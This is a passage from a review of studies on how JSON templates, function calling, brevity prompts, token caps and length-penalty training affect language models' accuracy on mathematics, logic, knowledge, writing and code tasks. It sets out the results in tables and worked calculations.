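| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

An XML version of the template gave similar results, so JSON's brackets and quotation marks probably did not cause the drop. Sonnet's score barely changed, although the later reruns, which scored 60 and 63 per cent, make that result less certain.

In a separate batch, Fan tested templates ranging from a single answer field to the full version. The light template had a reasoning field and an answer field, and the medium one consisted of an approach, numbered steps and an answer.

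| Model | Free form (%) | Answer only (%) | Light (%) | Medium (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

No model lost as much as a point with the light template. Losses grew with template size for every model except Sonnet. The templates differ in length, number of fields and nesting, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each.

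The answer-only template differs because it leaves no field for working. GPT-4o's score fell sharply with it, to 17 per cent. The other models' scores held up, which suggests that they did some working outside the template or didn't need to write it down.

Forced function calling had an even stronger effect. In function calling, a developer describes a function and the model supplies its input values. If the developer forces the call, the model may supply those values without writing any reasoning first. GPT-4o mini scored 60 per cent in free form, 51 in JSON mode, 34 with the long template and 10 under forced function calling. Its median answer length fell from 752 tokens in free form to 328 under the forced call.

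The collapse came from making the function call compulsory. When the call was optional, GPT-4o mini used it for 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57 per cent. GPT-4o often wrote its reasoning and made the call in the same response, and it also scored 57 per cent, compared with 56 per cent in free form. An overseer who wants to let only a function call reach the outside world can still let the model reason before making it.

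### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that a JSON instruction slightly improved Claude Haiku 4.5's mathematics score, while Fan found a 36-point loss. The experiments differed in several ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500, all levels of difficulty | 100, hardest level only |
| Template | Reasoning and answer | Restatement, values, approach, checked steps, answer |
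| Maximum output | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Free form (%) | 91.8 | 88.7 |
| JSON instruction (%) | 92.9 | 52.5 |

Harder problems alone cannot explain the gap. With the light template, which closely resembles the one in the April study, Haiku scored 90.3 per cent on the hard problems, higher than its freeform score in the same batch.

Most of the gap comes from the truncation described earlier, because the long template used up tokens before Haiku reached the calculation. Fan recovered most of the loss just by doubling the limit:

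| Maximum output (tokens) | Answers cut off (%) | Accuracy (%) | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 49 | 52.5 | 36.2 |
| 4,096 | 9 | 81.7 | 7.0 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 84.0 | 4.7 |

The remaining 4.7-point difference at the April study's limit could come from the longer instructions, the extra fields or chance. If 15 of the 100 results had changed between conditions, a 95 per cent interval from a single run would extend about 7.5 points either side of the estimate.

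The two studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, a short template did not lower Haiku's score, and a long one lowered it only slightly once Haiku had enough tokens to finish. The GPT-4o mini result is stronger evidence that a long template can interfere with reasoning, since raising the model's limit to 8,192 tokens moved its score only from 34 to 36 per cent.

### How far headroom explains the losses

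Fan attributes the remaining differences to headroom, meaning how far a task lies below the limit of what a model can do. A model with plenty of headroom can keep track of brackets, field names and required contents while it solves the problem. When a task is near the model's limit, keeping track of these interferes with its reasoning. When a task is far beyond the limit, the model has little accuracy to lose. Format requirements should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on very easy and very hard tasks, and most on tasks in between.

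Under the template, none of the four models in the main experiment lost a significant amount on GSM8K, where all scored at least 90 per cent in free form. Across 16 combinations of model and harder task, models that did worse on the other hard tasks tended to lose more (rank correlation 0.50, p = 0.047). When Fan replaced Haiku's 34-point loss with the 4.7 points measured at the higher token limit, the correlation rose to 0.67.

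In a harder test, Fan gave Claude Opus 4.7 competition problems from AIME, graduate science questions from GPQA, and mathematics problems from HLE. The model scored only 28.8 per cent on the HLE problems when answering in free form.

| Test | Questions | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Cost (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 133 | 10 | 3 | 5.3 | 0.09 |
| GPQA | 198 | 17 | 9 | 4.0 | 0.17 |
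| HLE | 500 | 41 | 40 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The HLE result is what the theory predicts for a task that is mostly too hard. AIME and GPQA together give p = 0.024, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the data. On AIME alone, the 95 per cent interval for the loss runs from about 0 to 10.5 points. This is reason to doubt that fixed formats don't reduce the performance of strong closed models, but it doesn't establish a loss.

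The AIME result also fits the headroom explanation poorly. Opus solved 96.2 per cent of the problems in free form, and by Fan's own rule of thumb, templates are safe when a model scores above 90. A few problems can still be at the edge of a model's ability when its average is high, but then the average is a poor guide to headroom.

The headroom explanation also leaves out training. In the April study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OLMo 3.1 32B had almost the same freeform score in mathematics, at 91.8 and 91.4 per cent. A JSON instruction raised Haiku's score by 1.1 points and lowered OLMo's by 4.7. Practice with JSON during training could explain the difference, and GPT-5.4 nano's failure in XML also suggests that practice with a format matters. Headroom helps in choosing test tasks, since an evaluator who uses only easy questions will probably find no loss in performance. But it does not predict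 the loss well enough to replace measuring it.

### Studies that found no loss

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, reported no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks in three notations for labelled data, JSON, XML and YAML. To separate the effect of format from the effect of other instructions, they also varied the role the prompt gave the model (chef, detective, judge or artist). They ran McNemar's test for each role and combined the results.

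The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, each counted at two significance thresholds. Format had a significant effect in two of the 24 at the 5 per cent level and three at the 10 per cent level. Chance would produce about 1.2 and 2.4 significant results at those levels, so the results are compatible with format having no effect in any comparison.

These non-significant results are also compatible with moderate losses. The templates had only two fields, reasoning and answer, and templates that short did not lower GPT-4o's scores in Fan's experiment either. GPT-4o scored at least 94 per cent in free form on three of the eight tasks, which left little room for a template to show an effect. Another task had only 40 questions, and even an 8-point difference in its average score, 25 per cent in free form and 33 in JSON, was not significant. Yuan and colleagues showed that short templates probably had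 little effect on GPT-4o on these tasks, but a set of non-significant tests cannot support their claim of "no causal impact".

The results for the other models support a more limited conclusion. The reasoning model o3 was consistently resistant to format effects, while four smaller models showed effects in 7 of 24 scenarios. Function calling beat format instructions for GPT-4o on five of the eight tasks, which is further evidence that function calling does little harm when the model has room to reason.

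Later in 2026, *Ask, Relax, or Act?* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,080 decision tasks about people's preferences and constraints. Accuracy rose from 95.5 to 98.3 per cent when an explicit JSON requirement replaced the original, looser output requirements. All of the gain came from matching tasks, where correct answers rose from 231 to 264 out of 270. The original prompt was not truly freeform, so the gain may come from a clearer request.

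A format can also change answers to questions that have no right answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for things like the name of a tree and found that requesting a data format such as JSON made the answers more conventional on average. The most distinctive models changed most. Accuracy tests would miss this effect, which matters for brainstorming and other tasks where variety is useful.

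None of the models in these accuracy tests is among the strongest of late 2026. The trend in closed models is encouraging for short JSON templates, but the tests provide little evidence about how current systems handle long templates or unusual formats.

### Letting the model finish first

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues compared two-stage generation, which does this, with filling in the template directly. Two-stage generation significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in only 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points.

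The second stage, reformatting, can still lower accuracy. When the prompt described LaTeX to Qwen3 8B only through formal rules, accuracy on the logic puzzles was 36.3 points below the freeform baseline. With two examples in place of the rules, it was 4.5 points above. The model started from the same freeform answers both times, so the loss must have happened during reformatting. Such errors are easy to detect by comparing each reformatted answer with its original.

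Constrained decoding may be safer once the reasoning is complete. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six Qwen models solved Last Letter problems in free form and then put their answers into JSON. Constraining the second stage raised accuracy for all six, by 1.1 to 2.7 points, though for the three older models the gains were smaller than the reported spread of the scores.

Another option is to let the model write a reasoning trace before it fills in the template. Lee and colleagues found that this improved accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 points, but reduced it in 11. Some of the gain is not specific to templates, since a trace also helps when the model answers in free form. For example, it raised Qwen3 32B's free-form mathematics score from 84.4 to 93.7 per cent.

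A fairer test allows a trace in both conditions. The average loss from a fixed format was then within 3 points of zero in 16 of 18 combinations of model and subject. This test may still understate the loss for some models, because a weak freeform baseline makes a template look less harmful. OLMo 3 7B's freeform score on logic puzzles fell from 69.3 to 51.7 per cent when it wrote a trace, perhaps because some traces reached the 8,192-token limit. For Opus 4.7 on AIME, extended thinking reduced the measured loss from 5.3 to 2.3 points, which was not significant.

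Fan's delayed-format prompt, which asks the model to think first and format afterwards in a single response, also seems to work well. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3 per cent with the long template to 82.0 per cent, recovering about 80 per cent of the loss. GPT-4o mini's rose from 37.4 to 56.7 per cent, recovering about 87 per cent.

However, the delayed prompt also used a much shorter template, similar to the medium one. Haiku scored 86.0 per cent when it filled in the medium template directly, so the shorter template could explain all of its recovery. GPT-4o mini scored 47.1 per cent with the medium template, about 10 points less than with the delayed prompt, so the delay probably helped that model. Fan ran these batches separately, which makes small differences unreliable. A cleaner experiment would use the same template before and after the reasoning, with a token limit high enough for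 the model to finish both.

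## The cost of length limits

A long template can use up tokens that a model needs to work through a task. A length limit directly reduces the tokens available, and how much this hurts performance depends on how the limit works. People use the term "length limit" for at least four interventions, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

| Intervention | Example | What the model can do about it | How firmly it controls length |
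|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for brevity | The prompt says "be concise" or "use at most 50 words" | Plan a shorter solution | Loosely |
| Cutting the output | Software stops the model at 2,048 tokens | Nothing, unless it knows the limit | Exactly |
| Training for short reasoning | Training gives a higher reward for short correct answers | Learn to solve problems in fewer steps | On average |
| Limiting the visible answer | The answer may have 100 words, but the reasoning trace has no limit | Reason at length, then summarise | Loosely if the prompt sets the limit, exactly if software does |

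Asking for a shorter reasoning trace may have little effect on its length. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* requested different token budgets from two Qwen3 models, a request for 256 tokens produced 433, and the models used only part of the larger budgets. Accuracy hardly changed. Graphs of these results should plot accuracy against the number of tokens produced. Plotting it against the requested budget would make it look as if shorter reasoning were just as accurate, when the length of the reasoning mostly didn't follow the request.

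### One curve for many prompts

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) is the broadest comparison of brevity prompts. They tested 31 prompts on MATH-500 and on 500-question samples from GSM8K and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some prompts limited the number of words, letters, tokens or steps. Others changed the style, for example by asking for bullet points or Chinese. The models, all from 2024, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B.

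The table shows some of GPT-4o's results on MMLU-Pro mathematics.

| Instruction | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 586 | 81 |
| Be concise | 415 | 80 |
| Respond in Chinese | 326 | 75 |
| Use only numbers or equations | 222 | 79 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79 |
| Use only bullet points | 185 | 75 |
| Give only the final answer | 10 | 42 |

"Think step by step" is the closest of these to a freeform baseline. Telling GPT-4o to ignore grammar removed about two-thirds of the tokens and lowered the score by 2 points, or roughly half a point per 100 tokens removed. Cutting the output further to a bare answer lowered the score by another 37 points, or about 21 points per 100 tokens. An average loss per token would therefore be misleading, because the loss depends on how tight the limit is.

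When Lee, Che and Peng plotted accuracy against length, most prompts fell close to a single curve. They concluded that the length of the reasoning matters far more than its style. This held best for stronger models and easier questions. GPT-4o mini, however, scored 68.8 per cent with 189 tokens when it used only numbers or equations, but 56.6 per cent with 259 tokens when it abbreviated its words. An unusual abbreviation can split into several tokens, so abbreviated text may look shorter without using many fewer tokens. An evaluator who wants to use a particular style should test it instead of predicting its accuracy from a curve based on other styles.

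### Why the curve is smooth

The smooth curve could mean that each question becomes gradually harder as the model gets fewer tokens. At the level of single questions, however, Lee, Che and Peng found something closer to a switch. On one MATH-500 problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with the prompts that produced more than about 53 tokens and wrong with the rest, apart from two exceptions. They call this threshold the question's token complexity: the smallest number of tokens with which a given model can solve it. If question i has the threshold τᵢ and the model writes t tokens, then:

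result = 1 (right) if t ≥ τᵢ, and 0 (wrong) if t < τᵢ

Although each question switches from wrong to right at a single threshold, accuracy over many questions with different thresholds rises smoothly with length. If a model uses L tokens on every question, its accuracy is the share of questions whose threshold is L or lower. Suppose there are ten questions. Nine have thresholds of 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 120, 200 and 400 tokens, and the model cannot solve the other one at any length. It scores 40 per cent with 50 tokens per question, 60 per cent with 100, 80 per cent with 200 and 90 per cent with 400. Going from 200 to 400 tokens adds only one right answer because only one question has a threshold in that range.

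The researchers estimated each threshold by choosing the length that best separated right answers from wrong ones across the 31 prompts. On average, these thresholds classified between 90 and 97 per cent of the answers correctly, depending on the model and dataset. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because if a model gets a question right with 28 of the 31 prompts, a threshold below the shortest answer classifies 90 per cent of the answers correctly even if length had no effect. The researchers also tested the thresholds on the same answers they had used to choose them. A stricter test would choose the thresholds using some of the prompts and use them to predict the results of the others.

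*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) found a compatible pattern by sampling several answers to each question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and grouping them by length. Very short answers failed consistently. Accuracy rose sharply past a certain length, then levelled off and sometimes fell.

Thresholds depend on the model as well as the question. On GSM8K, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97 per cent and Claude 3.5 Haiku 95 per cent when they reasoned step by step, but the average threshold was 18 tokens for Sonnet and 42 for Haiku. Two models with nearly the same freeform baseline could therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy under a tight limit.

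### How much shorter the reasoning could be

Giving every question the same number of tokens wastes tokens on easy ones. Lee, Che and Peng calculated how many tokens a perfect allocation would save. They took the idea from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that covers how far a message can shrink for a given amount of error. Their version replaces message size with length and error with wrong answers.

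The best strategy spends exactly τᵢ tokens on each question the model is going to solve, starting with the cheapest, and none on the rest. The smallest average length that gives an accuracy of α is then:

T*(α) = (1/n) × the sum of τᵢ over all questions with τᵢ ≤ q

Here n is the number of questions, and q is the token threshold that a share α of them do not exceed. In the ten-question example, 90 per cent accuracy requires an average of 96 tokens per question (960 in total) under perfect allocation, compared with 400 per question under equal allocation. An average of 16 tokens per question gives 50 per cent accuracy under perfect allocation but only 10 per cent under equal allocation.

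For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro mathematics, the calculated minimum needed to reach the highest possible accuracy was 121 tokens per question. The model used 586 tokens when prompted to reason step by step and 415 when told to "be concise". Across the models and datasets, the "be concise" prompt made answers 1.2 to 1.5 times shorter, while at the calculated minimum they would be 2.6 to 11.2 times shorter.

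A real model is unlikely to reach the bound, because it would need to have each question's threshold in advance and write exactly that many tokens. But the bound depends on thresholds estimated from 31 prompts, so a better method of shortening could beat it. Asking GPT-4o to estimate how many tokens it needed, then reason within that number, did slightly worse than telling it to ignore grammar and used more tokens. Having the model answer first without reasoning, then reason at length only if that answer was wrong, came much closer to the bound. This requires a checker that can always tell right answers from wrong ones, which an overseer will rarely have outside a test.

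### Limits on current reasoning models

The models in that study averaged at most a few hundred tokens per answer, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. Many developers offer an effort setting to control this. In both developers' and outside tests, accuracy usually rises with effort but by less at each step, much as it does on the curve for prompts. *PetriBench* (2026), a set of reasoning puzzles, shows this pattern across several families of models. It also shows that settings with similar names can produce very different numbers of tokens, so one developer's "low effort" is not comparable to another's.

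More reasoning does not always improve accuracy. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that the highest reasoning setting lowered accuracy for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and for GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The technical report for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smooth relationship between effort, length and accuracy on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code. When the same model worked as a coding agent, higher effort always produced longer output, but accuracy levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings in most of the tests. Results from short questions are therefore a poor guide to how a length limit affects an agent's accuracy.

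The loss from reducing effort may also appear only when problems get large. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 answered two equivalent versions of each problem consistently. At medium and high effort, the model stayed nearly perfect up to a problem size of 1,024, but at low effort its consistency fell to 78 per cent at that size. At twice that size, even with high effort, accuracy was 94 per cent on the original version and 65 per cent on the equivalent one, although no answer was cut off.

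Small average losses can matter to users. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown slightly worse results but much less delay on most tasks. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change in April.

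Unlike lower effort, a strict cap leaves some answers unfinished and the rest untouched. With a cap of 24,000 tokens, one model in the logical reasoning study was right on 100.0 and 99.6 per cent of its finished answers to the two versions, but on only 87.0 and 79.1 per cent of all prompts. Reporting only finished answers would have hidden nearly all of the loss. Even caps that look generous can interrupt many traces. In one test in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a cap of 4,096 tokens stopped 44 per cent of them, and a cap four times as high still stopped 11 per cent.

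### Training a model to reason briefly

Training can make a model answer briefly by default, without an instruction or a length cap. The result depends heavily on how the training rewards short answers.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, tried a simple length penalty on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model they had already trained on school mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 for each token. After 50 training steps, the average GSM8K answer had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. Accuracy also fell on the three other sets of mathematics problems, by 7 to 14 points.

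The arithmetic of the reward explains much of this. At 0.005 per token, saving two tokens is worth as much as one percentage point of accuracy:

average reward before training = 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 ≈ 0.147

average reward after training = 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 ≈ 0.209

The model became less accurate, but its reward went up. The 18-point drop in accuracy therefore reflects how heavily the researchers penalized tokens, and a weaker penalty might have produced a smaller drop. They reported only one penalty strength. They ran this experiment as a comparison for their own method, which replaces parts of the written reasoning with internal numerical states. That method would not make reasoning easier for an overseer to check, since the replaced steps would no longer appear as text.

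Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, designed a reward that puts correctness first. During training, they recorded the shortest correct solution the model had found for each problem. A correct answer earned 1 if it was no more than 10 per cent longer than that record and 0.5 if it was longer, while a wrong answer earned nothing. The training also gave more weight to problems the model rarely solved. After training, Qwen3 8B used 77 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose on all five mathematics benchmarks, by an average of 3.4 points. On MATH-500, its answers shrank from 5,315 tokens to 756 while accuracy rose from 93.0 to 94.2 per cent.

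Longer answers contain more that can be cut. Llama's 78 tokens included little besides the necessary steps, but Qwen's thousands probably included a lot of repetition and checking. Reward design matters too, as Bian and colleagues showed by changing the reward for long correct answers when training a 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Reward for a long correct answer | MATH-500: accuracy (%) | MATH-500: tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy (%) | AIME 2024: tokens |
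|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 81.0 | 4,636 | 27.9 | 12,019 |
| 0.7 | 84.8 | 2,343 | 35.8 | 7,557 |
| 0.5 (the default) | 82.2 | 1,417 | 28.8 | 5,350 |
| 0.3 | 70.4 | 651 | 16.9 | 2,781 |
| 0 | 43.6 | 314 | 7.9 | 1,510 |

A long correct answer received a reward of 0, no more than a wrong one, and the model learned to give very short answers that were mostly wrong.

The default setting may seem not to reduce accuracy because it is compared with the model before training, which had not practised on the roughly 40,000 mathematics problems used in the experiment. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice. The models in the 0.7 and 0.5 rows had the same practice, and the one under stronger pressure for brevity scored 2.6 points lower on MATH-500 and 7.0 lower on AIME. The AIME figure is uncertain because the contest has so few problems, but this comparison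 is fairer than the one with the untrained model. Measuring the effect of brevity on accuracy properly would require training another copy on the same problems with no reward for short answers.

In other experiments, the effect on accuracy also depended on how length was penalized and how hard the questions were. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a fixed penalty on every reasoning step severely lowered a 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME. Spreading a total penalty evenly over the steps avoided this, and weighting it by step gave the same average accuracy with 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that rewarding short reasoning shortened Qwen3 1.7B's traces at every level of difficulty but had inconsistent effects on accuracy. Accuracy on the hardest questions changed little because the model was already getting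 them wrong.

On simple tasks, a length penalty may remove unhelpful text. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to judge whether stories were flawed. A length penalty cut the average response from 115 tokens to 17 and raised accuracy from 88.7 to 91.9 per cent. The researchers expect a penalty to be harder to balance in long-form writing.

### Short attempts and imposed limits

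A model's shorter attempts at a question are often its better ones, but this does not necessarily mean that a length limit would help. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then compared the attempt with the shortest reasoning trace, the one with the longest and a random one. For a 49B model from Nvidia, average accuracy on three mathematics contests was 63.4 per cent for the shortest, 47.7 for a random attempt and 28.9 for the longest.

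None of these attempts was short because of a limit. A model may finish early because it happened to find a good approach and run long because it started with a bad one, so stopping a long attempt early doesn't give the model a better approach.

Suppose that in half of its attempts a model finds a good approach at once, uses 5,000 tokens and is right 90 per cent of the time. In the other half it starts badly, uses 15,000 tokens and is right 50 per cent of the time.

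accuracy with no limit = 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 per cent

accuracy with a cap of 10,000 tokens = 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45 per cent

The short attempts are 20 points more accurate than average, yet the cap costs 25 points.

Hassid and colleagues also found that models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of the questions as on the easiest third. A single cap would therefore mainly affect hard questions, even though shorter attempts at the same question tend to do better. Their comparison excluded attempts that did not finish within 32,768 tokens, the ones a cap affects most directly.

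Their results do support a different way of using short reasoning, which is to start several attempts at once, stop when the first few finish, and take a majority vote among those. This often matched or beat voting over all the attempts while using fewer tokens. It works by selecting good attempts, and it still uses more tokens than a single attempt. They also trained Qwen 2.5 32B on short traces, and it averaged 57.9 per cent on the contests, compared with 56.3 per cent when trained on random traces. But its reasoning was only 6 per cent shorter, so this is weak evidence about the effect of much tighter limits.

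*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) did impose brevity, and reported a gain of 26 points for large models. It asked for fewer than 50 words on mathematics problems and 10 on reading comprehension. The gain came from 115 problems, chosen from 1,485 because small models had done better on them than large ones. Any change of prompt would probably raise the large models' scores on problems selected this way, since some of their failures would have been chance results of the original wording. A second neutral prompt would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity. The experiment also does not show how brevity would have affected the other 92 per cent of the problems. Even within the chosen set, brevity did not help large models catch up with small ones on reading comprehension, and asking for the answer alone gave worse results than asking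 for a brief answer.

### Limiting what the reader sees

A limit on the visible answer should not affect the solution if the model can reason at length before answering. There is less evidence on this case, but it gives some reasons for caution.

In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss in performance. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

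The words between tool calls may have mattered more than those in the final response. An agent reads its own earlier messages, so a note such as "the test fails only on empty files" can guide its next step as well as inform the user. This is a guess, because Anthropic did not report separate results for the two limits. Testing them separately would show whether limiting only the final response is harmless.

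Short answers can also be less accurate, particularly when the question contains a false assumption. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based on satirical articles. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A model can name a country in one word, but needs a sentence to explain that no such plan exists. The researchers requested a brief answer in some prompts and kept others neutral. A panel of three models then judged whether each answer presented the satire as fact.

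Brief prompts made 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, significantly worse at resisting the misinformation, by up to 20%. The other six showed no significant difference, but the test could have missed moderate losses. It used brief prompts for about 446 questions and neutral ones for the remaining 430, so the results could not be paired by question. For a model that answered 60% of the questions acceptably, a 95% interval would extend about 6.5 percentage points either side of the measured difference.

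Those models are now old. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), a later round of the same benchmark, reported that newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted misinformation little or no better than their predecessors. Reasoning models were better at refuting false claims stated directly, but no better at handling leading questions. The report does not compare brief and neutral prompts, so the size of the brevity effect in these models is unknown.

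*Phare* tests whether a model accepts a falsehood, not whether a correct answer leaves out something important. Suppose the full answer about the cellar is "If the rain has stopped, the pump will probably clear it in 30 minutes", and a length limit cuts this to "30 minutes". A parser would mark both versions correct, but someone who reads the short one during a storm may come back to a flooded cellar. An evaluator can measure this loss as with a paraphrase, by counting how many of the freeform answer's conditions and warnings remain in the short one.

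## Which tasks lose most

Most of the performance losses reported so far were measured on mathematics tasks, because their answers are easy to score. The same restriction can hurt performance on other tasks much more or much less, but percentage points are not always a good way to compare losses across tasks.

### Comparing losses across tasks

Suppose a template lowers a model's score from 52 to 45 per cent on four-choice questions and from 84 to 77 per cent on open questions. Both costs are 7 points. However, a model that guessed every answer would score about 25 per cent on the four-choice questions and almost nothing on the open ones. A fairer comparison uses only the performance above chance:

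share lost = (freeform score − restricted score) / (freeform score − chance score)

four-choice questions: (52 − 45) / (52 − 25) = 7/27 ≈ 26 per cent

open questions: (84 − 77) / (84 − 0) = 7/84 ≈ 8 per cent

To see why this is fairer, suppose the model either solves a question or guesses at random. To score 52 per cent, it must solve 36 per cent of the questions and guess a quarter of the rest correctly. To score 45 per cent, it must solve only about 27 per cent. Real models can often rule out an option without solving the question, so the correction is approximate. It is also unstable near chance. With a baseline of 30 per cent, a drop of 4 points would be 80 per cent of the performance above chance, and a few lucky guesses could produce it.

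If a model answers nearly every question correctly in free form, a restriction can make the work harder without changing many results. This ceiling effect may partly explain why Fan's long JSON template barely changed scores in school mathematics. When scores are very high, it helps to count errors as well, because a fall from 98 to 96 per cent doubles the number of wrong answers.

### Mathematics, logic and knowledge

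Lee and colleagues made 48 comparisons on each of three tasks, using six open models and short templates. The number of significant results differed widely across the tasks.

| Task | Questions | Significant losses | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 500 | 40 | 1 |
| Logic puzzles | 500 | 26 | 2 |
| Graduate science (four-choice) | 198 | 6 | 1 |

Science seems to lose almost nothing, but it had the fewest questions, at 198. If a quarter of the results changed between conditions, a loss would have to reach about 7 points to be significant, compared with about 4.4 points with 500 questions.

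The losses were proportionally larger in science, however. Excluding SmolLM3 3B, which scored below chance on the science questions, the format instruction alone lowered the other five models' scores by an average of 6.1 points in mathematics and 4.3 in science. Their average freeform scores were 84.4 and 48.7 per cent, so they lost about 7 per cent of their performance in mathematics and 18 per cent of their above-chance performance in science. The science estimate is less certain, but it gives no reason to think that templates are safer for science questions.

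On logic puzzles, the format instruction helped some models and hurt others. It lowered GPT-5 nano's score by an average of 11 points but raised the newer GPT-5.4 nano's by 10. Nemotron 3 Nano gained 8 points when the prompt asked for JSON. In free-form responses, it tended to fill in a table of answers before working through the clues, and early mistakes then led to others. The JSON reasoning field led it to work through the clues in order.

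Fan used the long template on a wider range of tasks. The table gives losses in points, so a negative number is a gain. The last column shows losses after the chance correction for GPT-4o mini, the model that lost points most consistently.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini: share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
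| Hardest competition mathematics | −5.0 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 26.0 | 43 |
| Logical deduction | −2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 12 |
| Tracking swapped objects | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 24.0 | 32 |
| Law, physics and philosophy | −1.3 | −2.3 | 10.7 | 19.3 | 47 |

GPT-4o mini lost the most points on mathematics, but it lost the largest share of its score on the knowledge questions. Those questions had ten options each, and the model scored only 51.3 per cent on them in free form. Each result comes from a single run of 100 questions (300 for the knowledge questions), so differences of a few points mean little.

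An average over subjects can also hide opposite effects. Haiku's small gain on the knowledge questions combines a 15-point gain in law with a 13-point loss in physics. Fan suggests that the template's numbered steps helped Haiku compare the options in law but interfered with the long derivations that physics needs. Truncation may also have contributed to the physics loss, as it did in mathematics.

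### Writing quality

Writing tasks can lose as much as mathematics tasks. Lee and colleagues gave five models 500 open-ended writing tasks and had GPT-5.2 judge the results. Without a reasoning trace, requiring LaTeX lowered quality scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points. GPT-5 nano lost the least, 4.8 points from a baseline of 61.7. Qwen3 8B lost more than a quarter of its score, falling from 51.5 to 37.8.

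As described earlier, most of this loss did not come from the judge penalizing markup. However, a point on a judge's quality scale does not equal a point of accuracy, and the scale has no obvious chance score to subtract. The finding that transfers best is that the drop was consistent. It was significant in 36 of 40 comparisons, including those with a trace or a second stage.

A reasoning trace, which recovers much of the loss in mathematics, did not help here. With a trace in both conditions, LaTeX lowered scores by 6.5 to 18.6 points. Two-stage generation worked better, reducing the loss to between 0.5 and 7.0 points when no trace was used. A trace lets a model plan an essay, but the model still has to write the sentences inside the LaTeX document, whereas in two-stage generation it writes them before any markup is added.

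The experiment tested only LaTeX, so it doesn't show whether JSON or Markdown affects prose the same way. It also doesn't show what a paraphraser would do to an essay's style.

### Text whose exact form matters

A program can fail because of one wrong character, so code is a demanding test of output formats. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, had five OpenAI models solve 164 short Python problems and return the code in free form, JSON or XML. They varied the format together with two other parts of the prompt, a role for the model and urgent language, and measured the interaction:

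interaction = score with all three − (baseline + effect of format + effect of role + effect of urgency)

The combinations lowered the pass rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, by 3 to 12 points more than expected from the separate effects. This extra drop was larger with JSON than with XML. The two GPT-4.1 models were less affected, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did better with a required format than without one.

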